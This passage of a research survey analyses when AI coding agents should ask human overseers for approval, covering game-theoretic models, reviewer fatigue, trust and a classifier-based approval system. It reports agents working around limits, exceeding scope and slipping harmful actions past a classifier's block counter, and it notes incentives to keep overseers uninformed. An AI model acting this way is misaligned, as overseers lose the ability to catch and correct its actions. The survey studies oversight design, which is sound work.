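If the AI knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't, it can always ask without making the result worse on average. It never needs to ask if it already knows everything relevant that the person knows. In most real cases, each knows something the other doesn't. The coding agent knows how it matched the rows, while the overseer may know that the sales team deliberately keeps two records for some customers.

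Giving the person more information can make the AI ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the person can see only the first digit, the AI's best plan is to always ask, and the pair average 1 point. If the person can see the full number, the best plan is for the AI to run one type of code without asking, which raises the average to 1.33, compared with 1.17 for always asking.

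A coding agent can write down what it knows. In the original example, if the AI tells the person which type of code it has, the person can allow only the two combinations that work. The average rises to 2 points, and always asking becomes optimal. Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal whenever the AI can communicate everything it has observed. If the AI can choose from only a limited set of messages, adding one more can make it ask much less.

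This result supports writing better approval requests, but it assumes that the person reads and understands the message, and that doing so is free. Garber and colleagues treat human feedback as free throughout, and note that earlier work showed the original game's main results require this assumption. They also consider a simpler kind of person, who infers nothing from the fact that the AI has asked. Giving such a person more information can lower the average result, so even an AI that is trying to help could have a reason to keep the person less informed, which would make it hard to supervise.

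### The Oversight Game

Both off-switch games involve a single decision. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the idea to a sequence of decisions in which the AI and the human learn from experience. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action, and a small added controller chooses to "play", which runs the action, or "ask". At the same time, the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". In Lee and See's terms, "trust" here is a form of reliance.

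| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | The proposed action runs | The proposed action runs |
| AI asks | The proposed action runs | The human can keep the action, replace it or shut the system down |

The human can change the outcome only if the AI asks and the human chooses to oversee rather than trust. Overman and Bayati exclude forced interventions to represent systems that work too independently for people to interrupt. Claude Code users can interrupt their agent, so they have more control than the human in this game.

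The main result, the *local alignment theorem*, concerns an AI that switches from asking to playing in one situation while the rest of its behaviour and the human's behaviour stay the same. Under two assumptions, if the switch doesn't make the AI worse off, it doesn't make the human worse off either.

The game must be a *Markov potential game*. This means that a single shared function, Φ, tracks both players' incentives: whenever one player changes strategy, that player's expected total reward changes by exactly as much as Φ. Each player's value, *V*, is therefore Φ plus a term that depends only on the other player's strategy:

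*V*ᴬᴵ = Φ + *U*ᴬᴵ(human's strategy)

*V*ᴴ = Φ + *U*ᴴ(AI's strategy)

The *ask-burden assumption* is that *U*ᴴ does not fall when the AI stops asking in a given situation, which means the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

The proof holds the human's strategy fixed, so *U*ᴬᴵ does not change, and any gain to the AI must come from a rise in Φ. The human's value rises by the same amount, plus any change in *U*ᴴ, which is not negative under the ask-burden assumption. If the AI gains 2 points and *U*ᴴ rises by 0.5, the human gains 2.5.

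The conclusion can fail if being asked is valuable in itself. Suppose *U*ᴴ falls by 3 points because the overseer no longer learns what the agent is doing. The AI still gains 2 points, but the human loses 1 overall. This is realistic because people in the flight simulation that Lee and See describe noticed more automation failures after a period of doing the monitoring themselves.

Overman and Bayati suggest that designers can satisfy both assumptions by giving the AI and the human the same reward. Any change that benefits the AI then benefits the human by definition, so the theorem adds little. The shared reward subtracts a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. It is difficult to write because someone must specify in advance which actions are unsafe. Anyone who could do that reliably for deletions could also write a rule requiring approval for the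 unsafe ones.

They also prove an approximate version for players whose rewards are not identical. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ at each step, a switch that benefits the AI lowers the human's total reward by at most 4κ ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a difference of 0.1, that limit is 40 points, close to the 50-point penalty for an unsafe action in their main illustration. The guarantee is therefore weak unless the rewards match very closely.

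### Two players who stop looking

The theorem compares the AI's choices while holding the human's behaviour fixed. If the human always trusts, asking only adds a burden, so the theorem correctly implies that switching from asking to playing harms nobody, even though the unsafe action still runs.

With the penalties Overman and Bayati use, the AI and the human can get stuck in unsafe behaviour. The penalty is 50 points for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. At a dangerous step, they lose 50 points if the AI acts without asking and the human doesn't oversee. If only one of them changes, they lose 50.1, but if both change, they lose 0.2. Never asking and never overseeing is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing alone. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe combination with the least possible oversight is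 also a Nash equilibrium, provided that some safe combination exists. They do not prove that learning will always find it.

With these numbers, the bad equilibrium is easy to escape when the proposed action is certain to be unsafe, because asking is worthwhile if the human oversees more than 0.2% of requests (0.1 ÷ 50). But if the action has only a 1% chance of being unsafe, the human must oversee more than 20% of requests. Overseers who caught as few dangerous commands as Anthropic's testers would not meet that threshold, and the AI would do better by never asking. Raising the penalty from 50 to 1,000, a reasonable change if the unsafe action could destroy a production database, would lower the threshold to 1%.

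### Tests with simulated overseers

Overman and Bayati first tested the game on a 10-by-12 grid. They trained a program to reach a goal along dirt paths, then put lava in three places on those paths without retraining it. The simulated human could recognise lava but did not know the way to the goal, so if the program asked and the human oversaw, the human chose at random among the moves that avoided lava.

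As the two players learned, violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. Both players started by intervening about half the time, and the rate fell to 28.2%. The result shows that an overseer with less skill than the AI can still keep it safe, as long as they recognise danger reliably. But 28.2% is a high rate for a person, since it would mean about eleven requests over forty commands.

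The starting point may also have helped. When one player asks half the time and the other oversees half the time, the two actions coincide about a quarter of the time, so the players soon learn that the combination works. An AI paired with someone who almost never oversees would have far fewer chances to learn this.

The second test used 144 problems adapted from ToolEmu, a collection of scenarios in which AI assistants use tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange but doesn't say how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. Overman and Bayati trained two versions of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one to play the AI and the other to play the human. They used 114 of the problems for training and the other 30 for testing.

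| | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| The AI asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| The simulated human oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

Over ten training runs, the average reward on the test problems rose from about −20 to 8.4. The models learned to tell risky steps from safe ones on problems they had not seen, and they coordinated without communicating. But each problem had only two or three risky steps, and the researchers had labelled the risks in advance to calculate the rewards. The results are also weak evidence about human attention. The simulated human learned to oversee almost every risky step because it was rewarded for doing so in training, and it could not get tired or have other work to do. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that tests with real people are needed.

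### Whether current agents stop

In the Oversight Game, safety depends on the AI's willingness to ask. Evidence suggests that current agents do not always hand back control when they reach a limit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its model Claude. In two of them, Claude worked around a limit on the data it could reach or on its web-fetching tool, when it could have stopped and reported it. In another, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

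These are examples, so they do not show how often agents fail to stop. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, affecting real people and organisations. The setting was unusual because the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so the rate does not carry over to ordinary coding. In other cybersecurity incidents, however, Anthropic found that its models kept to their assigned exercises and sometimes tried to end the task.

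A restriction is a much clearer signal than doubt about whether some rows are duplicates, so an agent that works around a restriction may also fail to ask when its only signal is its own uncertainty. The deferral models show when asking would be worthwhile, but their result holds only if the agent follows the rule. For the most harmful actions, it is safer to have software outside the agent enforce the request for approval.

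### An overseer who changes

None of these models treats the overseer's trust as a hidden state that can drift. In learning to defer, the expert's accuracy varies by case, but training relies on it staying the same over time. In the off-switch game, the human's level of error is fixed. In the Oversight Game, the human's strategy can change during training, but both players see the same state, which does not include the human's trust or fatigue. The game also trains the simulated human to oversee better, whereas long sessions with a mostly reliable agent may make a real person oversee worse.

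The database figures show how many points this omission could lose. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone needs the rows, and the overseer is attentive half the time. An agent that cannot tell when the overseer is attentive would lose an average of 0.18 points by asking, so it does best to stop every time and score 0. An agent that could tell would ask when the overseer is attentive and stop otherwise, scoring an average of 0.33 points. An agent with an imperfect estimate of attention would gain less.

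Researchers have begun to relax the assumption that the expert is fixed. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) concerns experts who vary, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites recent work on changing conditions and on controlling each expert's workload. An agent's overseer poses a further problem, because each request the agent makes can change how carefully the overseer reads the next.

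## Requests for review use up attention and change trust

An approval request takes the overseer's time, and it may also leave them more tired or less trusting when the next one arrives. In a POMDP, this effect belongs in the transition probabilities. Much of the research on when to ask for review assigns a fixed penalty to each interruption and assumes that the overseer is otherwise unchanged.

### The price of an interruption

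*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that reads a user's email and offers to schedule meetings. LookOut uses the text of a message to estimate the probability that the user wants help with their calendar. It can then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment, and it chooses the option with the highest expected value. The table gives invented values for each outcome.

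| | User wants help | User doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

With these values, the program does nothing if the probability is below 22%, asks if it is between 22% and 89%, and acts if it is above 89%. If the user is concentrating on something else and the value of an unwanted question falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the range for asking narrows to 36–86%. The program then leaves the user alone more often, but it also acts in some cases where it would previously have asked.

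Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is also more disruptive when the user is concentrating, which raises the threshold for acting. This holds for LookOut because opening a calendar window interrupts the user. But deleting rows from a database interrupts nobody at the time, so a coding agent that considered only the disruption to its overseer would be more willing to delete them without asking when the overseer was busy.

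LookOut also times its offers. Horvitz measured how long people spent on a message before opening the calendar, and found that they spent longer on longer messages, up to a limit. LookOut delays its offers to match this pattern. If the user doesn't reply, it withdraws the offer after a while.

An unanswered request causes more trouble when other people are waiting for the decision. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes software assistants that served a research group at the University of Southern California. Each assistant had to decide, for example, whether its user would reach a meeting on time. An early version learned when to pass this decision to the user, but then waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One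 assistant then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting because its user had not replied in time. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with *transfer-of-control strategies*, sequences of steps that the assistant plans in advance. Under the strategy H(5)A, for instance, the human has five minutes to decide before the decision returns to the agent. Other strategies include a step that buys time, such as postponing the meeting once by a longer period. To value a strategy, the assistant takes the quality of each possible decision, subtracts the harm done by waiting for it, and weights the result by the chance of getting that decision at that time.

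Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 points and the assistant's is worth 4. Each minute of waiting loses 1 point, up to 20 points. The user has a 60% chance of replying after two minutes, and otherwise replies only after all 20 points are lost. If the assistant decides immediately, the expected value is 4 points. If it waits until the user replies, the expected value is 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 10 = 0.8. Under H(5)A, the assistant asks the user but takes the decision back if there is no reply within five minutes, which gives 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × (4 − 5) = 4.4. Asking is therefore worthwhile only because the assistant can take the decision back.

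If the overseer doesn't reply, a coding agent should not take back the decision to delete the rows, because silence is not evidence that the deletion is safe. It could instead leave the rows alone or move them to an archive. A time limit also helps only when the overseer doesn't reply, and an inattentive overseer may reply within a second.

### Several agents and one person

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies a person who runs several agents at once. Each agent lacks one piece of information, such as which time zone defines a business day in a sales report. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the answer or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. It can also submit a question, which stays open while the agent carries on. The person is available in each period with probability *a*, and can then answer one question. If an agent finds the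 answer first, it withdraws its question.

A failed search still tells the agent something. Let *p* be the probability that the records contain the answer, and α the chance that a single search finds it if they do. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)ᵏ ÷ [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)ᵏ]

The divisor is the probability that *k* searches in a row fail, either because the answer isn't there or because the agent missed it every time. If *p* is 60% and α is 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to 21%, and after five it is about 2%.

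Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with no other work left can follow two thresholds. Before asking, it searches until a certain number of searches have failed. After asking, it continues to search while the person is unavailable, as long as

q(*k*) × (η + *w*/*a*) > *c*

Here *c* is the penalty for a search, η is the penalty for taking up the person's time with a question, and *w* is the penalty for one period's delay. The average wait for the person is 1/*a* periods, so the left side is the expected reduction in penalties from one more search. If *a* is 50%, *w* and η are 1 and *c* is 0.1, the agent in the example stops searching after five failures.

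How soon the agent asks depends on a separate penalty for interrupting the person when the question arrives. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent asks at once and searches while it waits. If it is 8, the agent asks after three failed searches, and if it is 60, after six. At 60, the agent searches longer before asking than it would afterwards, because once it has interrupted the person, more searching can't avoid the penalty.

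An agent with other work to do has a reason to ask sooner, because searching takes time away from that work and waiting for an answer doesn't. In one example, an agent with nothing else to do searches first and has a 50% chance of needing the person's answer. The same agent with one unit of work left asks immediately, and the chance rises to 75%. An agent that asks more often is therefore not necessarily wasting its overseer's time.

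The person also needs to know which question to answer first. A simple system would score each question separately, for example by urgency, and put the highest score at the top. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is optimal for every set of tasks, using this example:

| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that the records contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
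| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an average total loss of 6.10 instead of 6.14. If C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, for a loss of 7.36 instead of 7.65. A's agent will probably find its own answer while the person is answering B, which leaves the person free to help C. A and B are unchanged, so a score calculated from each task alone would rank them the same way in both cases.

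Calculating the best plan for many agents takes too long, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues' *Pairwise Coordination Policy* instead solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair. For each pair, it calculates how much the total penalty rises when the two tasks share a person instead of each having their own. Suppose two agents have no other work and cannot find their answers by searching. Each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for one and 1 for the other, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a penalty of 2. The policy adds these increases to the penalties for the separate tasks and chooses the plan with the lowest estimated total.

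On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and never exceeded it by more than 1.87%. On average, its cost was 18.2% lower than with always asking about the most urgent task and never searching, 30.6% lower than with asking in random order, and 28.7% lower than with searching once before asking.

Most of this saving comes from planning each task well rather than from coordinating tasks. A policy that planned each task as if no other task needed the person's attention had a cost only 1.24% above the optimum on average. Coordination helps more as more agents compete for attention. With 48 tasks, the pairwise policy's cost was 12.1% lower than the uncoordinated policy's.

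Wang and colleagues also had language models carry out purchasing tasks with a scripted person. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searching was costly, the pairwise policy asked 3.0 questions per set of four tasks, while the uncoordinated policy asked 4.0. The pairwise policy cost 11.2% less on average, but the saving varied widely across only ten sets of tasks.

The person in this model always answers correctly, so trust plays no part. Answering also doesn't tire them or make them less available, so the fortieth question is no more of a burden than the first. These assumptions are reasonable for a few clarifying questions, but much less so for a long series of approval requests. A person who wants a sales report, for example, probably knows which time zone they mean, and cannot answer a question about it by clicking "approve".

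### A reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate. After ℓ requests, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

The reviewer catches everything until ℓ reaches *C*, their capacity. Each further request then lowers their reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. If the database overseer has a capacity of 25, they have a 70% chance of catching a bad deletion after forty routine requests. If the agent had asked about only ten of those commands, they would be certain to catch it.

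In this model, an unnecessary request can make the reviewer miss a later mistake. Suppose the reviewer is past their capacity and one dangerous action is still to come. Another request lowers the chance of catching that action by two percentage points, so the request is worthwhile only if it has more than a 2% chance of exposing an equally dangerous action, which a request to list a directory would not have.

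The study applies the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, mostly difficult cases. Its author labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as too dangerous to run. A language model scored each action's risk, and the simulated reviewer received those that scored above a threshold. With a heavy penalty for missed dangers and no allowance for fatigue, the best policy was to send the reviewer almost everything. Fatigue changed that:

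| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, as the author acknowledges, and no real reviewers took part. The model also assumes a reviewer who starts out perfect, which is optimistic because Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Two thirds of the 125 actions needed review, but in ordinary work nearly every command is harmless, so the best share of actions to send for review would probably be much lower.

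Reviewers may also disagree about what is dangerous. A language model labelled the actions in the role of three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One simulated reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and another only 45. If real overseers differ this much, escalating to someone else could change the answer even when nobody is tired.

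Other researchers have assumed different patterns of fatigue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) assumes that a person's accuracy peaks after some work and then declines, and that only the cases the system sends them cause fatigue. But an overseer who has other work will get tired even if the agent never asks them anything.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) extends learning to defer with a neural network that judges an expert's current reliability from their recent record of right and wrong answers, without assuming that reliability changes in a particular pattern. The experts are simulated, but the paper cites evidence that real experts' reliability varies. In a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

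This decline means the radiologists raised more false alarms, whereas the tired reviewer in *Oversight Has a Capacity* misses more dangers. An agent that knew only that its overseer was less reliable than usual could not tell whether to expect wrong approvals or wrong rejections.

Mou and colleagues' method also requires knowing whether the expert's recent answers were right. A hospital may confirm a diagnosis later the same week, but a company might not discover a bad deletion for months. Planted errors would show immediately whether the expert was right, but they would require more requests for review.

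### How a request changes trust

Experiments with self-driving cars show that asking for help can also lower trust. These cars issue a *take-over request* when they approach a situation outside their design limits, and the driver must then steer. In one simulator experiment, 31 people supervised an automated car on a motorway while playing Tetris and repeatedly rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. The car issued two take-over requests to each person, and for 16 of them it also malfunctioned once between the requests.

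| Event | Trust before | Trust just after | Trust once the car was driving again |
|---|---|---|---|
| First take-over request, all 31 people | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Malfunction, 16 people | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second take-over request, 15 people with no malfunction | 5.72 | 5.12 | 5.02 |
| Second take-over request, 16 people after a malfunction | 5.99 | 5.80 | 5.50 |

Trust fell when the car asked for help, even though the car was working as its designers intended. Trust recovered after the first request and after the malfunction, but not after the second request. The second request came at the end of the drive, and the researchers took only one more rating after the car resumed driving, so trust may have needed more time to recover.

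In a second experiment, with 47 people and no take-over requests, the researchers told some participants in advance what could cause a malfunction and let them practise one. When the car later malfunctioned, average trust fell from 5.75 to 5.67 among the 12 people who had this preparation, and from 5.60 to 5.13 among the 11 who did not. The preparation did not significantly lower trust at the start of the drive. The groups were small, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the practice. Still, an agent might lose less trust if it explained at the start of a session which decisions it would hand back, and why.

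A request for review is useful if it lowers an overseer's excessive trust in the agent's deletions, but it may also lower trust in the agent's other actions. The overseer might then start checking package installations closely and have less attention left for the next deletion. These experiments asked drivers how much they trusted the car as a whole, so they cannot show whether drivers trusted it more for some actions than for others.

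Rewarding an AI for being trusted has another danger. If each request for review lowers trust, even briefly, the reward gives the AI a reason to ask less often, including when it should ask.

### Letting a classifier review first

Anthropic's auto mode reduces requests for review by having a second AI model, a classifier, do most of the reviewing. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing them within the project need no review. For most other actions, the classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same evidence with more reasoning before making a final decision.

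The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving something. Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Blocking a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
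| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | Allowing the action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Allowing the action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, but did not mention overwriting the project's history.

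Anthropic has since reported that the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and people who use auto mode may do different work from those who don't, so the gap may not be entirely due to the classifier.

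Screening also gives the overseer more reason to read each remaining request. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, and the classifier blocks 83% of harmful actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. If the overseer sees only blocked actions, about 17% of them will be harmful, compared with 0.1% if the overseer sees every action.

Usually, though, blocked actions don't reach the overseer as requests, because the agent looks for a safer route instead. Manual approval resumes after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count but not the total, according to Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*. Approving the action in the prompt resumes auto mode, so one careless click both runs that action and returns the screening of later actions to the classifier.

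Random false alarms would rarely trigger this rule. At a rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 reviewed actions on average to produce twenty of them. Repeated blocks suggest that the agent keeps trying something the classifier consistently blocks, and according to the documentation, this is usually because the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. In that case the user can resolve the problem, because they know which systems the agent may use.

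The rule gives weaker protection against an agent that keeps trying harmful alternatives. If the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions and its errors are independent, it has a 57% chance (0.83³) of blocking three in a row, which leaves the agent a 43% chance of getting a harmful action through before anyone sees a prompt. Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a block, but counting blocks does not by itself prevent this. In automated runs with no way to prompt a person, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues without a human decision. In an earlier version, reaching the limit ended the run.

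Auto mode does not estimate the overseer's trust or attention. It responds to what the agent tries to do, so it works immediately with a new user. It also spares the overseer most of the routine requests that would tire them. But when it returns control, its design assumes that the person will review the action better than the classifier did, and it treats someone who has been following the session the same as someone who has just returned from a break.

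Anthropic does not recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Users can add rules that require a prompt for particular commands in every mode, including this one, so the database's owner could still have a person review every production deletion.

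## A worked rule for handing back control

An estimate of the overseer's trust or attention is useful only if it changes what the agent does. A full calculation for the doubtful customer rows shows when it changes the agent's action. Every number in the calculation is illustrative, except the results of named studies.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone needs the rows. Deleting them loses 1,000 points if someone does and gains 20 points if they are true duplicates, while stopping scores 0. The expected score for deleting without asking is 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −31 points, so the agent would do better to stop.

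### Three overseers at the same button

The agent can also send a plain request, which shows only the command and an approval button. This deducts 1 point for the overseer's time and attention.

A careful overseer checks the request, catching 90% of harmful deletions and wrongly rejecting 5% of good ones. An overtrusting overseer reads it but takes the agent's word that the rows match, so they catch 50% and wrongly reject 2%. An overseer who is not reading catches 5% and wrongly rejects 1%. If *d* is the share of harmful requests that a reviewer catches, *f* is the share of good ones they reject and *c* is the cost of asking, then

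value = 0.95 × (1 − *f*) × 20 − 0.05 × (1 − *d*) × 1,000 − *c*

For the careful overseer, this gives 18.05 − 5 − 1 = 12.05 points. For the overtrusting overseer, it gives 18.62 − 25 − 1 = −7.38, which is worse than stopping. For the overseer who is not reading, it gives 18.81 − 47.5 − 1 = −29.69, which is barely better than acting alone.

### More evidence or a different reader

The agent can also add evidence to its request, such as a sample of the matched rows and its error rate on past deletions from the company's records. This carries a 3-point penalty because the request takes longer to read. The evidence brings the overtrusting overseer to an 85% catch rate and a 5% wrong-rejection rate, but doesn't change the rates for the other two overseers. Alternatively, the agent can escalate to a second reviewer, who has the same 85% and 5% rates, for an 8-point penalty.

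| Overseer | Plain request | Request with evidence | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 12.05 | 10.05 | 2.55 |
| Overtrusting | −7.38 | 7.55 | 2.55 |
| Not reading | −29.69 | −31.69 | 2.55 |

The agent cannot see which overseer it has, so it weights each row by its current belief. The next table shows this weighting for three beliefs.

| Chance that the overseer is careful, overtrusting, not reading | Plain request | Request with evidence | Second reviewer |
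|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 5.93 | 5.63 | 2.55 |
| 30%, 60%, 10% | −3.78 | 4.38 | 2.55 |
| 30%, 10%, 60% | −14.94 | −15.24 | 2.55 |

The plain request is the best choice under the first belief, the request with evidence under the second, and the second reviewer under the third. Trust and attention therefore call for different ways of handing back control, because evidence can correct misplaced trust only if the overseer reads it.

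Even when the overseer is probably careful, the plain request scores only slightly higher than the alternatives. Compared with the plain request, giving evidence scores 2 points lower if the overseer is careful or not reading, but 14.93 points higher if the overseer is overtrusting, so it is the better choice of the two once the chance of overtrust exceeds about 12%. If the agent can rule out overtrust, it should escalate once the chance that the overseer is not reading exceeds about 23%.

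A planner that tracked only the overseer's chance of catching a mistake could not make this choice. Suppose one agent knows its overseer is overtrusting, while another thinks its overseer is 53% likely to be careful and 47% likely not to be reading. In both cases, a plain request has a 50% chance of stopping a harmful deletion. But the first agent should send evidence, which is worth 7.55 points, and the second should escalate, because sending evidence would lose 9.6 points.

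We can also use the table to calculate the value of learning more about the overseer. At the third belief, an agent that could learn the overseer's true state before choosing would average 5.90 points instead of 2.55. A perfectly reliable test question would therefore be worth up to 3.35 points.

All of this has to happen before the deletion. Lin and colleagues note that deferring can recover the most before an agent commits to an action, and they argue that a measure of uncertainty should be judged partly by whether it gives a warning while recovery is still possible.

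### How realistic the improvement is

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much evidence improves approval decisions about actions that look harmless alone but complete something the user prohibited. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, but the request doesn't show that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows.

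The approval screen quotes the user's original instruction and shows the exact action and its combined effect with the earlier steps. Each claim links to a record that the reviewer can open. Monitoring software supplies these facts, so the screen doesn't depend on the agent's account. For the database case, the screen might quote the instruction to remove duplicates and show that the command would delete 212 rows that match on name but not on customer number.

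Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Prompt with exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
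| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from providing the facts at all. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, since after adjustment its 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

With these rates in the database calculation, the conventional prompt is worth −11.1 points and the consequence screen 1.2. The gain of 12.3 points is close to the assumed 14.9 but starts from a lower value. If evidence were worth only 1.2 points with an overtrusting overseer, the second reviewer would be the best option at the second belief as well as the third. Every other request the volunteers saw was unsafe, which probably kept them more alert than an overseer who sees one unsafe request a month.

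The second reviewer's 85% catch rate needs the same scrutiny, because escalating beats stopping only if the reviewer catches at least 80% of harmful deletions. In an experiment Skitka reports in *Automation*, 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, alone or in pairs, with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong directions. Adding a second person made no significant difference to how often crews missed a problem or followed bad advice. The co-pilots worked at the same screen and had multiplication problems to solve, so a reviewer who receives the request separately may do better. Crews explicitly trained about these two kinds of error followed fewer wrong directions, an average of 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary instructions.

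Harmful requests that reach a reviewer may also be harder to spot than average, because the agent has already failed to recognise them. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers offers some evidence that dangerous commands missed by software are also harder for people to catch. The testers caught 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the automated classifier blocked (15%), but only six of the 116 that it allowed (5%).

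### When the overseer makes no difference

If a harmful deletion costs only 40 points instead of 1,000, acting alone is worth 19 − 2 = 17 points. A plain request is worth 16.85 with a careful overseer, 16.62 with an overtrusting one and 15.91 with one who is not reading. Evidence and a second reviewer are worth less still. The agent should act alone whatever it believes about the overseer, so it has no reason to estimate their trust. Asking a careful overseer becomes worthwhile only when the harm exceeds about 43 points.

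Because of this limit, archiving the doubtful rows may be a better plan. The agent could do that alone without much risk if a mistake lost 40 points because somebody had to restore the rows. Archiving would be better even than asking a careful overseer to approve the deletion, as long as it gained at least 15 points, compared with 20 for deletion. But the archive has to be safe from the agent's later commands, unlike the backups that the PocketOS agent deleted.

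### An overconfident agent with nobody watching

The agent also has to estimate the chance of harm. Suppose it wrongly puts this at 1% instead of 5%, and is sure that nobody is reading its requests. By its own calculation, the options are:

| Option | Expected value if harm has a 1% chance |
|---|---|
| Act alone | 9.80 |
| Second reviewer | 9.31 |
| Plain request | 9.10 |
| Request with evidence | 7.10 |
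| Stop | 0 |

The agent acts, even though at the true risk of 5% its expected loss from acting is 31 points and escalating would have gained 2.55. With a careful overseer, the same overconfident agent would have valued a plain request at 16.81 points and asked. It therefore acts alone in the case where the overseer would not catch its mistake.

In this example, an agent with a careful overseer asks for review whenever it puts the chance of harm above 0.22%. An agent that is sure nobody is reading asks only above 1.06%. Between those figures, the agent acts alone only if it is sure enough that nobody is reading. Suppose it puts the chance of harm at 1% and knows that the overseer is either careful or not reading. It would then act alone once it was 91% sure that the overseer was not reading. With the rejection rates assumed here, 56 routine approvals in a row would be enough to bring it there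 from even odds, if the overseer's state did not change.

An error of this size is plausible. Kaddour and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's estimates of its chance of failing a coding task, made before starting work, averaged about 1%, but it failed 78% of the time. Failing a task is not the same as causing harm, but the errors were mostly overconfident. Across all three models and all methods of asking, 62% of the estimates for failed patches gave at least a 70% chance of success, while only 11% of those for successful patches gave less than 30%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that agents' stated confidence can help to rank cases but should not be read as a probability without recalibration.

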